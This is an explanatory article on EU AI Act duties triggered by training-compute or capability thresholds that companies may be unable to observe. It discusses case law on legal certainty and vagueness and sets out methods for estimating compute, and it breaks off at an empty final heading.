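# AI obligations triggered by compute, capability or usage thresholds that the regulated party cannot observe

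## How a number can trigger a duty, and why the party bound may not see it

Some AI laws impose duties on a company once a number passes a set value. The number may measure the computation that went into a model, the model's capability compared with other models, or how many people and firms use it. The company does not always know this number.

Suppose a software firm downloads a general-purpose language model and trains it further on legal contracts. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the firm becomes the "provider" of the changed model, with duties like those of a model maker, if its training took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The firm knows its own training took 2 × 10^23 operations, but the maker has never published the figure for the original. The firm is over the threshold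 if the original took 5 × 10^23 operations, but under it if the original took 10^24. It therefore cannot tell from its own records whether it must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and it could be fined if it gets this wrong.

A trigger is a condition that brings a legal duty into force when it is met. It is unobservable when it depends on a fact that the regulated party does not have and cannot easily establish. The contract firm faces such a trigger. The Commission anticipated this problem, and a firm that can neither learn nor estimate the original figure uses a fixed fallback value instead.

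### From model developer to end user

A language model consists largely of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these numbers using examples. Developers start with a large pre-training run on a lot of data, which builds the model's general capabilities. Fine-tuning is further training, usually much shorter, that specialises the model for some purpose.

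Both stages require arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. A model's total, called its training compute, typically grows in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so it reflects both the size of the model and the quantity of data. The European Commission chose compute as its measure partly for that reason, but concedes that it is an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. The Commission gives the example of a model with a billion parameters that took 370,000 hours of processor time and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. At the same rate, 10^25 FLOP would take well over five million hours.

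Several companies may stand between the original training run and the end user. Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, a model's "provider" is the party that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A downstream modifier fine-tunes or otherwise changes a model that someone else made. A system builder puts a model inside a product, such as a chatbot or a document tool, and has separate duties for that product.

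A system builder can take on the model maker's duties even without retraining the model. If a developer outside the EU has clearly excluded use of its model on the EU market, and a builder sells a product there that contains the model, the Commission treats the builder as the model's provider, which makes it responsible for a training run it had no part in.

Companies further down the supply chain know less about that training run. Under *Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a provider keeps one set of documents for the authorities and another for system builders. The Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines lists computational resources in the authorities' set. Its list for builders covers intended tasks, technical specifications, integration requirements and training data, but not compute. A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence,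 with the parameters public, owes neither set unless the model belongs to the Act's upper tier. These exempt models are also the easiest to modify, because anyone can download and retrain them.

### Triggers, presumptions, designations and safe harbours

A number can do different kinds of legal work, and the cost of misjudging it varies accordingly.

*Article 51* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The presumption holds unless the provider proves otherwise. The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will be met.

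A provider that disagrees with the presumption can send its arguments with the notification. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the duties still apply while the European Commission considers the case. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision. If it rejects the arguments, the duties have applied since the model met the condition.

A designation starts with the Commission, which can decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, that a named model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The provider's duties begin when it learns of the decision, so it does not need to measure anything to know that they apply. After six months, it can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. However, if the provider should have notified the Commission of the model and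 failed to, the Commission can designate the model and the duties apply from the day the model met the condition.

A safe harbour protects a party from a prohibition for as long as a condition holds. EU competition law has used market-share limits in this way for decades. A company that outgrows the limit loses its automatic protection, but its agreement is not unlawful for that reason alone, and the company can still defend it on the merits. A company that wrongly believes it is below a threshold that triggers a duty has no such defence, because it already owes the duty and is not performing it.

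### The two tiers of the AI Act's model rules

The Act sorts general-purpose models into a lower and an upper tier, with a compute figure marking the approach to each.

| | General-purpose AI model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Compute line | Above 10^23 FLOP, if the model can also generate language, or images or video from text | Above 10^25 FLOP |
| Source of the line | Commission guidelines | Article 51(2) of the Act |
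| Legal effect | Indication only, with exceptions in both directions | Presumption that the provider may rebut |
| Main duties | Technical documentation, information for system builders, copyright policy, public summary of training content | The lower-tier duties, plus notification, model evaluation, assessment and mitigation of systemic risks, incident reporting and cybersecurity |

The lower threshold is the less strict of the two. In law, a general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into many systems. The European Commission uses 10^23 FLOP as a rough proxy for that definition. It based the figure on eight widely used models of roughly a billion parameters, whose compute ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, so one of the eight fell below the threshold. A speech-transcription model at 10^24 FLOP is outside the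 rules if it can do little else, while a model below 10^23 FLOP is covered if it turns out to be broadly capable. The Commission's guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

The Act itself sets the 10^25 threshold, while the 10^23 threshold comes from the Commission's guidelines. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, was the Act's first major revision and left both thresholds unchanged. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. In the chapter on general-purpose models, it changed only a paragraph about codes of practice. The Commission can change the 10^23 figure by revising its guidelines.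 To change the 10^25 figure, it must adopt a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block.

Under *Article 101*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act, the Commission can fine model providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore EUR 15 million for every company with turnover below EUR 500 million. For a firm with sales of EUR 10 million, that is a year and a half of turnover. The European Union's 2026 regulation gave mid-sized companies the lower of two ceilings for certain infringements elsewhere in the Act, but not for those covered by Article 101. The Commission must keep each fine proportionate and can fine only intentional or negligent infringements. Article 101 leaves open how hard a firm must try to find a number in another company's files to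 avoid being negligent.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the powers to investigate, order corrections and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers, used its new powers within weeks, sending its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some of the requests concerned the safety and security of models. Others, according to Mondaq, went to more than 30 companies that had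 not published summaries of their training content. Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

A small modifier could still attract the AI Office's attention, even though few people there work on enforcement. Chloé Touzet of the advocacy group SaferAI told Soares that there are only about 35, and that they should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. But the 30-odd requests about training summaries concerned a lower-tier duty, which a modifier takes on when it becomes a provider. The AI Office may be able to find modifiers that haven't met this duty by checking who hasn't published a summary.

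### Four kinds of unobservable trigger

There are four reasons why a company may be unable to see the number that triggers its duty. Each reason calls for a different remedy, though more than one can apply in a single case.

In the contract firm's case, the fact is *held by someone else*. The model's developer has training records that show the compute used, or at least allow an estimate, and the modifier does not. Disclosure required by law or by the licence would solve the problem, but developers have commercial reasons to resist it, and the Act protects trade secrets in the information that providers pass to system builders. A modifier may get part of the answer from the list of models with systemic risk that *Article 52*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission to publish. The modifier could learn a model's tier from the list, but not its compute.

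Other facts *can only be estimated*, even by the party closest to them. A developer may have every log from its own training run and still lack an exact count of operations. The European Commission accepts any estimation method that the provider judges accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. With that margin, if a developer reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the true value could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, so it may be above the upper threshold even though the estimate is below it. Better measurement narrows this range, but a developer whose model comes close to the threshold will still be somewhat uncertain.

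Sometimes a duty depends on a fact that lies in the future. Under the EU AI Act, a provider must estimate a model's compute before the large pre-training run begins, and must notify the European Commission at that point if the estimate meets the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. According to the Act's recitals, providers are able to know this because training takes considerable planning and computing resources are allocated in advance. This fairly describes a single planned run but fits later work less well, because the Commission treats all further development by the same provider, even after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. A model can enter the market below the threshold and cross it months later through training that nobody had planned at the start. The Commission therefore expects providers to keep tracking their compute for as long as the model is in use. Within one company this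 is largely bookkeeping, but a duty that depends on how many customers will adopt a product is harder to foresee because other people make those decisions.

The remaining difficulty is that a threshold can depend on what other developers have built. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The European Commission expects that level to move as capabilities increase, so two identical models notified two years apart could be classified differently. A developer could test its own model perfectly and still not know whether it meets the threshold, because that also depends on its rivals' models.

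The compute presumption spares many providers above 10^25 FLOP from having to compare their models with the frontier. A provider still has to make that comparison if it wants to leave the upper tier by arguing that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. Below 10^25 FLOP, the presumption gives no protection, because Article 51 classifies any general-purpose model with high-impact capabilities as one with systemic risk, whatever its compute. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP that equals the best of its day therefore belongs in the upper tier.

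## What legal certainty requires of a threshold

Legal certainty is a general principle of EU law, and the EU's courts can annul legislation that breaches it. In *Intertanko v Secretary of State for Transport* (2008), the Court of Justice of the European Union defined it as a requirement that rules be clear and precise, so that people can ascertain "unequivocally" their rights and obligations and act accordingly. A company may understand a compute threshold and still be unable to act on it, because it does not know whether its model exceeds the threshold. Whether legal certainty protects that company depends on how far the principle extends beyond the wording of a rule.

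### How far the European principle extends

In a case about access to the electricity system, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2005) held that a burdensome rule must be both clearly worded and predictable in its application to the people it binds. A company cannot easily predict how a rule will apply to it if that depends on a figure in another company's files. The judgment can also be read more narrowly, as requiring only that officials apply a rule consistently.

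Under the same judgment, companies have no right to unchanged legislation, but the legislature must take account of traders' particular situations and, where appropriate, adapt how new rules apply to them. If the Commission lowered the 10^25 threshold, a developer halfway through a training run could not object to the change itself but could ask for a transitional arrangement.

A rule that was clear when written can also become unusable when a text it relies on is replaced. In 1996 the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a customs regulation that classified goods by a subheading of the EU's old tariff. A new tariff with significantly different subheadings had since replaced that tariff, and the Commission had not updated the regulation. The Court held that authorities could not apply the regulation to later imports, because operators could no longer determine its precise scope.

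The Court of Justice of the European Union directly addressed numerical thresholds in a dispute over the gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of Grail, a US developer of blood tests for cancer. Grail had no turnover anywhere, so the deal fell below the EU and national thresholds for merger review. The Commission nevertheless invited national authorities to refer the deal to it, and accepted the resulting request. The Court annulled the Commission's decisions. Its press release on the judgment, *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024), describes thresholds as an important guarantee of foreseeability and legal certainty, and says companies must be able "easily to determine" whether an authority has to examine their deal first. The Court wrote in the judgment, as quoted in MLex's *Illumina’s EU court win sees judges stand up for dealmakers’ rights*, that companies must be able to identify the right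 authority "easily and quickly".

This is the Court's most helpful formulation for a company that cannot see the figure that a threshold depends on. But merging companies can find their turnover in their own accounts, and the Court was protecting them from an authority that had intervened below the thresholds. It did not have to consider a threshold that depends on a third party's records. Someone who modifies an AI model could argue by analogy from the judgment, but it does not settle the point.

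### Penalties and professional advice

The standard is stricter where a breach leads to punishment. Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights both forbid courts to convict anyone of an act that was not an offence when they did it. The law must also define offences and penalties clearly. In *Intertanko*, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a law meets this requirement if people can know from its wording, and if necessary from the courts' interpretation, which acts and omissions will make them criminally liable. Fines under the AI Act are administrative, but the Court would probably still consider this principle when reviewing them, as it did for competition fines in *Dansk Rørindustri v Commission* (2005).

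The European Court of Human Rights' *Cantoni v. France* (1996) is a leading case on how much doubt Article 7 allows. Michel Cantoni managed a supermarket in Sens, where he sold vitamin C, antiseptic alcohol, hydrogen peroxide and mineral supplements. A criminal court fined him 10,000 francs because French law allowed only pharmacists to sell "medicinal products". Appeal courts disagreed about such goods, and the one in Douai classed vitamin C as medicinal in 1987 and as non-medicinal in 1988. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints first, found a violation of Article 7 by fifteen votes to nine.

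The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found no violation. It accepted that general categories leave grey areas at their edges, and held that this is compatible with Article 7 if the provision is "sufficiently clear in the large majority of cases". France's highest criminal court had taken a consistent line since at least 1957 and had never upheld a decision that such a product was not medicinal, which Cantoni should have found out. A law can be foreseeable even if people need legal advice to work out its consequences to a reasonable degree, and the Court expects professionals to take special care. Later case law, summarised in a separate opinion in *Baldassi v. France*, includes "appropriate legal advice" in the test itself.

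Cantoni's uncertainty was about the law. He knew what was on his shelves, and a lawyer could have told him how the highest court classified it. A lawyer can also tell the firm that retrains a language model on contracts what "more than a third of the original compute" means, but cannot supply the original figure. The firm may have to ask an engineer to estimate it, and a court that expects special care from professionals could well expect the firm to do so.

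The one-third rule would probably survive a general challenge under the *Cantoni* test. Fine-tuning is usually much shorter than the original training, so most modifiers can be sure they are below a third without knowing the exact figure. Only those that retrain a model heavily are in real doubt, and a court might still find a fine on one of them unfair.

### Fair notice in the United States

US courts address similar questions under the constitutional guarantee of due process. In *United States v. Williams*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2008) restated that a conviction violates due process if the statute does not give a person of ordinary intelligence fair notice of what it prohibits, or has so few standards that it encourages seriously discriminatory enforcement. Courts call such a statute "void for vagueness".

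*Williams* was about a law against offering or seeking child pornography. Guilt depended on what the defendant believed about the material, or wanted others to believe. A lower court had found the law vague, partly because it could imagine close cases. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a statute is vague if nobody can say which fact counts, as with earlier laws against "annoying" or "indecent" conduct, but not merely because a fact is hard to establish. When it is clear which fact matters but the fact is hard to prove, the requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt protects the defendant.

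By that reasoning, a compute threshold is not vague. But the decisive fact in *Williams* was the defendant's own belief, which the defendant knew and the prosecution had to prove. When a trigger is unobservable, the regulated party itself does not know the decisive fact. A high standard of proof at trial is of limited use to a company that must decide, months or years earlier, whether to draw up documentation.

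*Vagueness as Impossibility*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, offers more support to a company that cannot tell whether it has crossed a threshold. It re-examines a century of Supreme Court cases and finds that the Court generally struck down statutes that required people to conform to unknowable facts and upheld those that depended on known or knowable ones. The article traces this principle to *Dr. Bonham's Case* of 1610, in which the English judge Edward Coke wrote that courts could hold an Act of Parliament void if it was impossible to perform. On this view, the defect in many "vague" statutes is that nobody can be sure of complying with them.

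One statute in the article's survey required firms to pay workers "the current rate of per diem wages in the locality". Part of the employer's difficulty was finding out what others were paying. But even complete payroll records would not have produced one correct figure, because employers paid different wages and the statute did not define which of them was "current" or where the locality ended. For the contract firm, a single document from the model's developer could settle the question, so the wage case is weaker support for that firm than it first appears.

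The vagueness doctrine is a closer match for thresholds based on capability. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a provision that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes that posed a "serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine how each crime was ordinarily committed and decide whether that version was risky enough. According to *Vagueness as Impossibility*, the provision failed because it left open both how to measure the risk and how much risk was too much. A developer that must decide whether its model matches "the most advanced models" could raise both objections, since it needs a way to measure capability and a level to compare the result with.

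People whose conduct a law clearly covers generally cannot challenge it for being vague as applied to others, according to the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress. If a US law set a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a developer that trained a model with 10^26 FLOP could not argue that a firm close to the threshold would struggle to tell whether the law applied to it. There are exceptions, since the Court in *Johnson* struck down that entire provision.

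### A clear rule and a knowable fact

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller listed clarity and possibility as separate requirements of law, and a rule can meet either one without meeting the other. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he described eight ways a ruler can fail to make law at all, including issuing rules that nobody can understand and requiring conduct beyond the powers of those affected.

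The same separation applies to the facts on which a rule depends. "More than 10^25 FLOP" is a clear condition once the law settles which operations count. But a particular party's ability to find out whether a model meets it depends on records, measurement and access, which better drafting of the number would not provide.

| | The party can find out the decisive fact | The party cannot readily find it out |
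|---|---|---|
| The rule is clear | Merger review above a set turnover, which the companies can read in their accounts | Provider status above a third of the original model's compute, if its developer has not published the figure |
| The rule is unclear | Cantoni's vitamin C, which he could inspect but not confidently classify | Capability equal to "the most advanced models", if rivals keep their best models private |

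Legal advice and court rulings can help a party interpret an unclear rule, but a party that cannot observe a relevant fact needs disclosure of that fact, an accepted way to estimate it or a substitute figure. A guideline that defines a threshold more exactly may even leave a company worse off if the definition includes operations the company has no record of.

Fuller's possibility test is harder to apply to unobservable triggers than it looks. The contract firm can comply with the AI Act whatever the missing number is, by drawing up the documentation and publishing the training summary anyway, but it cannot perform the duties only when it owes them. The employers in the wage case could likewise have complied by paying more than anyone else in the region, and the Supreme Court still struck the statute down. Being possible to comply with therefore does not make a rule fair if compliance requires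 much more than the legislature meant to demand. Still, because compliance is possible, it is usually an overstatement to say that duties of this kind command the impossible.

### The argument from foreseeability

The case against penalties under unobservable triggers can be put in four steps:

1. A penalty is fair only if the party could foresee it.
2. To foresee it, the party needs access to the fact that decides whether the duty applies.
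3. A party bound by an unobservable trigger lacks that access.
4. It is therefore unfair to penalise that party for failing to perform the duty.

Strict liability, which is liability without fault, is a difficulty for this argument. In some countries, a shop that sells contaminated food may commit an offence even if nobody in the shop could have detected the contamination. The shopkeeper can foresee that selling food carries this risk, but not that a particular tin will lead to a fine. If foreseeing the general risk is enough, the contract firm meets that standard too, because it knows that heavy retraining can make it a provider and it chose to retrain. The argument therefore needs foresight about the particular case, which strict liability does not require.

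Legal systems limit strict liability. Parameswaran, in a paper on criminal intent, notes that the Model Penal Code, an influential template for US criminal law, allows it only for non-criminal offences that carry nothing worse than a fine. Fuller accepted strict liability in civil law for activities such as blasting, because a company knows in advance that it will have to pay for any damage and can treat this as a cost of the work. He regarded strict criminal liability as the most serious breach of the principle that law should not demand the impossible. A fine of up to EUR 15 million for a small firm is hard to place on this scale, because it is formally only a fine but can put the firm out of business. The AI Act partly avoids this problem by limiting fines to intentional or negligent infringements.

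The claim that foresight requires access to the decisive fact is weaker. The law often requires people to act without knowing the relevant facts, and tells them what to do in that situation. French lawyers, for example, must report suspicions that clients are laundering money. In *Michaud v. France* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights rejected a lawyer's complaint that the term "suspicion" was too uncertain. Strasbourg Observers (2012), a blog on the Court's work, criticised the reasoning for going well beyond earlier case law on what professionals can foresee, and warned of a slippery slope. Whatever the merits of that criticism, the duty depends on the lawyer's own suspicion, which the lawyer can observe without knowing whether the client is a criminal.

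Tax law has a similar device for facts about other people. When a business sells a service across an EU border, who owes value added tax can depend on whether the customer is a taxable business. The seller cannot see the customer's tax file. Under the EU's Implementing Regulation 282/2011, unless the seller has information to the contrary, it can generally treat an EU customer as a business if the customer provides a VAT number and the seller confirms that the number, name and address are valid. A party therefore does not always need to know the decisive fact if it can establish another fact that the law accepts in its place. The Commission's fallback value for modifiers works on the same principle.

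A party's lack of access is a matter of degree. The contract firm could ask the developer for the figure, pay someone to estimate it, or choose a comparable model whose developer publishes its compute. If it did none of these, it would be partly responsible for its own ignorance. In *Intertanko*, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that serious negligence involves a patent breach of a duty of care that the person "should have and could have complied with", given their knowledge, abilities and individual situation. Article 101 of the AI Act refers only to negligence, so a lesser failure may be enough. If the Court considered the firm's situation in the same way, it could still expect more from a multinational with a research department than from five people with a rented server. For other triggers, no inquiry could establish whether the threshold is met, because that depends on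 future events or on a rival's unreleased model.

Penalising a party that lacked access to the relevant information is not necessarily unfair if the law excuses reasonable mistakes. In *Teleos* (2007), British companies had sold mobile phones free of VAT because the phones were supposed to go to another EU country, but the transport documents supplied by the buyer were false. The Court of Justice held, partly on grounds of legal certainty, that the tax authority could not claim the VAT from sellers who had acted in good faith, taken every reasonable measure and played no part in the fraud. *Legal Certainty in Tax and Customs Judgments of the Court of Justice*, a 2024 article, describes the principle as "of utmost importance" in tax and customs law because of the financial consequences, and finds inconsistencies in how the Court applies it.

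US courts rely on a requirement of knowledge or intent to uphold statutes that might otherwise be too vague. *Vagueness as Impossibility* criticises this practice because defendants can know every relevant fact about their conduct and still not understand that an unclear statute covers it. The criticism does not apply to a clear rule triggered by a hidden fact, because what defendants lack in that case is knowledge of the fact. A law can address this problem directly by punishing only those who knew the fact or carelessly failed to discover it.

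An excuse of this kind removes the fine but may leave the duty in place. If a modifier reasonably believed it was under the one-third line but was in fact over it, it has still been a provider all along, and the Commission can order it to comply. By then it may have lost the records it needs for the documentation. In *Teleos*, by contrast, the Court protected the sellers from the tax as well as any penalty.

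The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its four steps suggest. A penalty is unfair if the party made the inquiries reasonably expected of a company in its position and the law gave it no substitute for the number it could not find. Companies would still need to know how much inquiry is enough, so an unclear standard of care can replace the unknown number as the source of doubt.

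### Precise rules and flexible standards

A legislature can fix the content of a duty in advance with a rule, such as a speed limit of 100 km/h, or leave courts to settle it afterwards under a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed". *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the two. Rules typically take more effort to create, because the legislature has to work out the right answer beforehand, while standards tend to take more effort to use, both for people deciding how to act and for courts judging them later. People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can easily determine what it means for them.

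A simplified version of this comparison shows what a hidden number does to it. Suppose a rule costs R to write and each of n companies spends r to apply it to its own case. A standard costs S to write and s per company to apply. Leaving aside the costs of courts and of bad outcomes, the rule is cheaper overall when

n(s − r) > R − S.

If a rule costs EUR 1 million more to write than a standard, but 500 companies would each spend EUR 2,000 on advice about the rule instead of EUR 10,000 on advice about the standard, the companies save EUR 4 million in total. The rule is therefore cheaper overall by EUR 3 million.

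Suppose the rule depends on a number that the companies do not have, and each spends an additional amount h to find or estimate it. The left-hand side becomes n(s − r − h). If h is EUR 9,000, each company spends EUR 11,000 on the rule, and the rule costs EUR 1.5 million more than the standard. Once h is as large as s − r, extra companies no longer help the rule recover its higher drafting cost. Drivers spend little to obey a speed limit because cars have speedometers, and the calculation would be very different if another company held the reading.

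A numerical threshold also produces errors that a standard can avoid. It covers some cases that do not matter and misses some that do, because a number such as training compute is only a proxy for what worries the legislature. Legislatures normally tolerate such errors because a numerical threshold makes the law predictable. A company that cannot see the number is exposed to the errors but does not get the predictability. It must pay for expert opinions, as it would under a standard, but it cannot escape the duty by showing that its conduct was harmless, unless the law provides a way to do so. The AI Act does provide one, by letting a provider try to rebut the presumption that applies at 10^25 FLOP.

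Kaplow distinguishes when a law gets its content from how simple or detailed it is. A hidden threshold is simple, and the legislature has fixed it in advance. But the company may learn whether it has crossed the threshold only after it has acted, when an authority obtains the original developer's records and calculates the ratio. In that respect, the company is in much the same position as under a standard.

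The size of h depends partly on who does the searching. If 500 modifiers each estimate the compute of the same model, they pay for the same information 500 times and may get different answers. The developer could publish its figure once at little direct expense, but the savings would go to the modifiers, some of which compete with it.

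## Counting training compute

A developer would have to estimate its model's training compute before publishing it, because nobody counts each operation in a training run. The estimate depends on the method and on which computation the developer includes. For a model near 10^25 FLOP, these choices can determine whether it falls in the AI Act's upper tier.

### Why legislators chose compute

Legislators care about what a model can do, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that people often discover a model's capabilities only after training or even release. A developer can estimate compute earlier, because it has to plan and pay for its processors before training starts.

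Compute also correlates with capability. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites data on 231 language models in which larger training runs produced better predictions of text. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also spares developers with little money. The study recommends using the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer examination, because a fixed level of capability becomes harder to track by compute as algorithms become more efficient.

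*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the regimes it examines has an independent technical way to confirm a reported compute figure. In principle, outsiders could easily check a figure with help from cloud companies, which know roughly how long a customer used their processors without having to see the model or the data. But Erben and colleagues consider it unclear whether the AI Act gives the authorities access to cloud companies' data. They suggest requiring two separate estimates from each developer and looking for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute.

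According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can also evaluate models itself. But tests of a finished model show its abilities and give only a very rough idea of how many operations were used to train it, so the Commission still depends heavily on the developer's own records.

### Two ways to estimate it

The European Commission describes two common methods in its guidelines. The first starts from the hardware:

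C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of processors, L the number of seconds they ran, H the most operations each could perform per second, and U the average share of that maximum they achieved.

One of the Commission's examples is an image generator that took 200,000 processor-hours to train, or 7.2 × 10^8 processor-seconds. With a peak of 3 × 10^14 operations per second and 50% utilisation, the calculation is

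C = 7.2 × 10^8 × 3 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP,

which the Commission rounds to 10^23. The developer had published the processor-hours, but the Commission had to assume the 50%. At 40% utilisation, the model would have used only 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP and fallen below the lower tier's threshold.

The second method starts from the model's design. For many language models, a good approximation is

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

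where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training data. The 6 comes from the way training works. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, then about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens therefore used

C ≈ 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12 ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

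This formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models are divided into parts and use only some of them for each token, so a developer that entered the full parameter count would overstate its compute.

The hardware method needs no such adjustment, but utilisation is hard to determine precisely. Suppose a developer runs 4,000 processors for 90 days, each with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. At 35% utilisation the total is 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, and at 30% it is 9.2 × 10^24, which is below it.

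The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. Modern processors can perform roughly twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so a developer that switches to 8-bit arithmetic may finish sooner and pay less without reducing its FLOP count.

### What counts and what does not

The Commission uses two definitions of training compute, so one model can have two correct figures. For models outside the upper tier, it counts only computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters. To decide whether a model has crossed 10^25 FLOP, it uses a broader cumulative total, which should generally include all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities.

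The broader total includes some synthetic data, training material that other models generated. It leaves out much of the computation behind distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "parent". It also leaves out the training of reward models, which score a model's answers so that it can learn from the scores.

| Computation | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
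| Generating private synthetic data | Yes, including samples the developer discards |
| Training the models whose parameters a developer merges into a new one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
| Failed experiments, and research that only taught the staff something | No |
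| Evaluations and safety tests that do not improve the model | No |

The European Commission gives reasons for some of these choices. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts, because the developer needed them all to find the ten. Compute used to generate public synthetic data does not count, because a developer may be unable to tell that data apart from everything else on the internet.

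The rules can put equally capable models on opposite sides of the threshold. Suppose one developer trains a model directly with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Another uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train a parent model and then 5 × 10^24 to train a student that is as capable as the first developer's model. The presumption covers the first developer's model but not the student, although the second developer used almost four times as much compute in total. The student would be in the upper tier only if its capabilities matched those of the most advanced models or the Commission designated it.

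Distillation can save a great deal of compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, cites the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its parent's capabilities for about 3% of the compute. Meta trained its smaller Llama 4 models partly by distilling a much larger one. But there is a good reason to leave out the parent's compute, since counting it would put every student of a very large model over the threshold, including students small enough to run on a phone.

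The treatment of synthetic data is stranger, because it can give equally capable models different totals. Suppose two developers each use 8 × 10^24 FLOP for training and 3 × 10^24 to generate the same kind of data. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 for a developer that keeps its data private, but 8 × 10^24 for one that puts its data online. Few developers would publish their data merely to stay under the threshold, since competitors could then use it, but one that was going to publish anyway also gets the lower total.

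These inclusions can also prevent a developer from calculating its own training compute. A company that pays to generate private training data with another company's model does not normally know that model's size, so it cannot count the operations. The uncounted share can be large. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data with OpenAI's GPT-4o took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4. The same problem arises when a developer merges parameters from models that other companies trained.

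More detailed rules would settle some of these cases. But Erben and colleagues warn that each new definition gives developers a reason to choose techniques that fall just outside it, and that new techniques can appear in less than a year.

### The 30% margin

If a provider's estimate is E and the true amount is T, the 30% margin that the Commission allows means

0.7 × E ≤ T ≤ 1.3 × E.

If the estimate E is about 7.7 × 10^24 or less, the true amount is certainly no higher than 10^25, because 1.3 × E is no higher than 10^25. If E is more than about 1.43 × 10^25, the true amount is certainly above 10^25, because 0.7 × E is above it. Between those two values, a developer can follow the guidelines perfectly and still not know whether its model is above the threshold.

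The upper end of this range is almost twice the lower end, so the problem affects more than a few unusual models. Epoch AI has published a list of 33 models that it estimates used at least 10^25 FLOP, the newest from mid-2025. Six have estimates inside the uncertain range, including Mistral Large and Huawei's Pangu Ultra, both at 1.1 × 10^25. Epoch AI could not confidently rule out another 22 models.

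Outsiders' estimates have larger errors than the 30% the Commission allows. Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. Where developers have published too little, it often infers compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, so a regulator that relied on it would have placed the model in the wrong tier.

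The Commission partly avoids the difficulty by telling providers, in its guidelines, to act on their estimates. A provider whose estimate is 9 × 10^24 does not have to notify, but must keep monitoring its compute. One whose estimate is 1.1 × 10^25 must notify, even though the true amount may be lower, and cannot subtract 30% to get below the threshold.

Article 51 refers to the amount of computation used, not the provider's estimate of it. If a provider carefully estimated 9 × 10^24 but the true amount was 1.1 × 10^25, the presumption would have applied all along. The provider would have a strong defence against a fine for negligence, especially since the guidelines require it to document its assumptions and the uncertainty of the result. Its defence would be weaker if it had made several estimates and reported only the lowest.

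### Forecasting and the two-week deadline

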